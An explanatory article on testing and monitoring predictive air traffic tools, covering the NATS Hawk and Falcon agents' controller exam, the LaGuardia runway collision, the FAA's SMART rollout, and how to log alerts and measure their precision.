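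The agents controlled simulated traffic in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for training. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training material. Falcon uses an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and levels. Each agent worked three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded four competencies on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read the reports together and gave the final verdicts:

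| Agent and test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in everything. Neither lost separation in any exercise, but both failed on safety because trainees must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the aircraft received no further instructions. In comments on Hawk, the assessor listed six failures to ensure separation in this sense and one unsafe clearance.

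An agent that lost separation in half of its runs would still complete three runs without a loss one time in eight, so three clean runs are weak evidence that it is safe. An instructor can see an unsafe method long before it leads to a loss of separation, which is a good argument for using expert assessors.

The researchers also had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, to check whether instructors agree. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64, far above chance. The scores for agents were as consistent as those for trainees. But instructors still differed, which is a reason to have several reports and a separate assessor.

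Hawk's improvement is harder to judge. Its developers revised it after reading comments on what had gone wrong in January. They never had direct access to the exam exercises, but if the August test used the same three, the comments could have led them to fix problems specific to those exercises. Using new exercises would have made the test stronger.

The exam was also easier than the one trainees take. The agents sent instructions through a software interface, so the exam did not test radio work. It left out human factors, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. Passing would not have given an agent any legal status, though the team plans to discuss more formal assurance with the regulator.

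For predictive tools, the study's most important omission is that the agents worked alone, without advising a controller. It therefore can't show whether controllers would notice a bad suggestion or keep their own picture of the traffic. Falcon's plans might be the harder of the two agents' to check at a glance because, according to Carvell and colleagues, it tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. To test advice, researchers would have to give controllers the same exercises with and without an agent's suggestions, include some unsafe suggestions, and have instructors grade the controllers.

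### LaGuardia and the truck without a transponder

Even a thorough test of predictions can miss hazards that are missing from the model's input data. In March 2026, an Air Canada Express regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. A controller had cleared the truck to cross and then told it to stop.

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, is meant to warn the tower of such conflicts, but it predicted none. The truck had no transponder to identify it and report its position, so the system depended on other sensors to follow it. According to the NTSB, several vehicles were close together near the runway, their tracks merged and separated, and the system could not form a track with high enough confidence. The prediction software may have worked as designed on the data it received.

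The runway status lights did come on, because the system only had to track the aircraft to trigger them. They were red as the truck entered the runway. Drivers, like pilots, must obey these lights, but this driver had a clearance and was responding to an emergency.

The accident shows why developers should count conflicts involving vehicles the system can't follow as misses. Suppose that a runway alert catches 95 percent of conflicts between aircraft and vehicles it can follow, but can reliably follow only 80 percent of vehicles. Its real recall is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent. An offline test built from the system's own tracks would still give 95 percent, because it would leave out the other vehicles. Developers need a separate record of where vehicles were, such as video or the vehicles' own GPS logs. They can also drive a line of trucks without transponders across a closed runway and check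 what the tower display shows.

The FAA is extending surface surveillance to many more airports through its Surface Awareness Initiative, which gives towers a display of the positions that aircraft and equipped vehicles broadcast. AirPro News' *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026) reports that the agency switched on the 100th of these systems in September 2026. The US Department of Transportation plans to have them at 200 airports, and replacement surface radars at 44, by the end of 2028.

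A tower without a surface display will be better off with one, but a display based on broadcasts can't show a truck that doesn't broadcast. Radar can detect such a truck, though the problem at LaGuardia was turning detections into a reliable track. Fitting transmitters to every vehicle that may enter a runway would address the missing broadcasts more directly.

Installation counts are also weak evidence that a system is ready to use. The aviation magazine Airways makes this point about the new surface radar at Washington's Reagan National airport. The radar is one of several data sources for the airport's ASDE-X, and its installation date doesn't show that it has passed its tests or entered service.

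### SMART, a forecast for the whole airspace

The largest new American prediction tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), forecasts much further ahead. It is meant to show where too many flights will need the same airspace or airport, so that people can change schedules and routes before take-off.

The FAA announced on June 22, 2026 that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, to build SMART. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, puts the contract at $875 million and names Palantir and Thales as the losing bidders. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services, the new data system for the FAA's national Command Center. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within that system.

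Descriptions of its lead time vary widely:

| Source | Lead time |
|---|---|
| FAA announcement of the contract | Days, weeks or months |
| Press report at the launch | Hours or days |
| Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | One and a half to two hours |
| Department officials before the contract | Up to six months |

*FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) gives the launch figure, and *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo) gives the six-month figure. These figures could all be correct for different functions. A forecast made six months ahead can compare airline schedules with an airport's usual capacity, but it can't predict a thunderstorm. A useful evaluation would report accuracy separately for each lead time.

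It should also be clearer who acts on the output. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a planning layer that gives the agency and aircraft operators a shared view, and says controllers remain responsible for separation. Managers at the Command Center will use the underlying data system to adjust schedules and routes. But AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Duffy as saying "a controller will get a notice" to change one aircraft's path slightly, long before a conflict.

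Predicting conflicts between two aircraft and forecasting overfull sectors require different tools. If errors in the predicted distance between two aircraft grew by 0.2 nautical miles for each minute of lead time, as in the earlier conflict-probe example, the standard deviation two hours ahead would be 24 nautical miles. Two aircraft at the same altitude that the software predicted would meet exactly would then have only about a 17 percent chance of passing within 5 nautical miles of each other. Most path changes made in response to such a warning would be unnecessary. Forecasting that a sector will be too full is far more realistic, because many of the errors in individual flights cancel out.

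SMART went into limited use around Washington on September 21, 13 weeks after the contract announcement. AirPro News lists the area's three large airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. Ryan reports that FAA personnel must review its recommendations.

That requirement helps only if managers review the recommendations carefully. If they accept nearly every one, the recommendations may be excellent or the managers may have stopped checking. The FAA could find out which by including some deliberately poor recommendations in simulator sessions and counting how many the managers reject.

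### Support, doubts and a fast expansion

The controllers' union, NATCA, supports the wider modernisation. Its president, Nick Daniels, called new technology a "force multiplier" in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) and did not expect it to compete with controllers for work. He spoke in April, before the FAA awarded the contract, so he was not judging SMART in use.

Airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, have more experience with this kind of software. Those at Alaska Airlines were sceptical at first. The airline's Bret Peyton told NPR (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026) that it took a while to convince them that the software was a decision aid and wouldn't "run rogue". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results.

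This fits the evidence that people learn to trust a tool by watching it work. But Peyton gives a manager's account, and acceptance doesn't show that dispatchers reject the software's bad suggestions. Dispatchers can also learn from their decisions more easily than traffic managers can. A dispatcher who accepts a shorter route can see the flight arrive early, while a traffic manager who delays forty departures never sees the congestion those flights might have caused. NPR reports that sceptics also doubt whether software that helps an airline's dispatchers can scale up to all American airspace.

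Other critics question the priorities and the schedule. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the objection that SMART won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, one of which is staffing. The FAA employs around 11,000 controllers and wants 12,563, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*. Analysts cited by PhocusWire, a travel industry publication, think the schedule may be too optimistic.

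The FAA expects the software to increase capacity and ease controllers' workload. Better-timed traffic could do both, but controllers may be no less busy if managers use all of the improvement to accept more flights. This may have happened with iFACTS in Britain. An error could also affect safety without putting any aircraft in immediate danger. If SMART overestimates how many flights a thinly staffed sector can handle, the sector's controllers may be overloaded two hours later.

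Members of Congress asked for a pause in the Washington rollout. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes their concerns as about testing and oversight. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that the FAA instead extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres in November. The system is not yet finished. An FAA official told The Air Current that operational validation would start in the autumn and full implementation would come by the end of 2028.

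The expansion came 51 days after the launch. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, that would only rule out serious problems that occur more often than about one day in 17. The period also included no midwinter snow and missed the main summer thunderstorm season, when good flow forecasts matter most. The company may have done much of its testing before the launch, since its software was already in commercial use.

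As of early December 2026, the FAA appears to have published no human-factors results for SMART, such as how often managers override it, whether they catch its errors, or how workload changes in the sectors that receive the rerouted traffic. A fall in delays wouldn't answer these questions, and it could also result from a mild winter.

### What to record once a tool is in use

Whoever runs a tool has to decide before the first day of service what to record, because nobody can recover missing data later. For a go-around predictor, the log should include:

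- every score, including those too low for an alert, with the model version and threshold;
- the input data as the model received them, including gaps and delays;
- whether the display was on and when the alert appeared;
- what the controller did afterwards, and when;
- whether the aircraft landed, and who initiated any go-around.

Scores below the threshold should be recorded too, because without them analysts can't work out what a different threshold would have done. Records of events should come from a separate source, as the LaGuardia case shows. Investigators also need the software's inputs so they can reproduce what it did before an accident. In its concept paper, EASA asks for recording for both monitoring and investigation.

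If controllers worry that managers will use the logs to judge them, they may follow alerts they doubt so that they don't have to justify ignoring them. The organisation can reduce this pressure by keeping its analysis of the tool separate from staff assessments.

### When to change the threshold

One bad month is rarely a good reason to change the alert threshold. Suppose a tool gives 100 alerts a month and 60 percent are correct in the long run. The number of correct alerts in a month will usually vary between 50 and 70 by chance alone. A manager who investigates whenever a month falls outside that range has about a 32 percent chance of investigating needlessly at least once a year, even if the tool hasn't changed. Waiting for two poor months in a row, or using wider limits, prevents many of these needless investigations.

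If performance really has changed, the remedy depends on the cause. Under the cost rule, the organisation should change the threshold when the harm from a false alert or the benefit of a correct one changes, for example because a new departure route no longer conflicts with the go-around path. If flights with a score of 60 percent now go around only 40 percent of the time, the scores need correcting and the threshold can stay the same. A fall in precision may need no remedy if the only cause is that go-arounds have become rarer.

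A new threshold or a retrained model changes the tool, so the tool should go through offline testing and shadow running again. The organisation also has to tell controllers about the change.

### Measuring precision when people act on alerts

Operators' responses can distort measured precision a great deal. Let P be the true precision, meaning the share of alerts that the event would have followed if nobody had reacted. Let a be the share of alerts that operators act on, k the chance that their action prevents an event that was coming, and m the chance that it causes one that wasn't. The log will then show

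measured precision = P(1 − ak) + (1 − P)am.

Suppose a tool's precision would be 60 percent if nobody acted on its alerts (P). If operators act on 80 percent of alerts, and their actions prevent half of the events without causing any, measured precision is 36 percent. A manager who raised the threshold in response would remove useful alerts. If the actions instead prevented nothing but turned a quarter of the false predictions that operators acted on into real go-arounds, measured precision would be 68 percent. An order to go around would turn every such false prediction into a real go-around. For SMART, the share of events that action prevents (k) could be close to 1. When airlines move flights away from a predicted bottleneck and it never forms, a correct forecast looks like a false one.

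Developers could estimate P by secretly withholding a few alerts at random. This would be unacceptable for a collision warning. It is risky even for a go-around prediction, because controllers who rely on the tool may be less prepared when it gives no alert. Announced periods with the display off are safer, since controllers know they have to manage without it.

If the display were off 5 percent of the time, a tool that gives 1,200 alerts a year would produce about 60 that controllers would not see. That is enough to estimate a precision of 60 percent to within about 12 percentage points. The same periods would show how well controllers still anticipate go-arounds without the tool.
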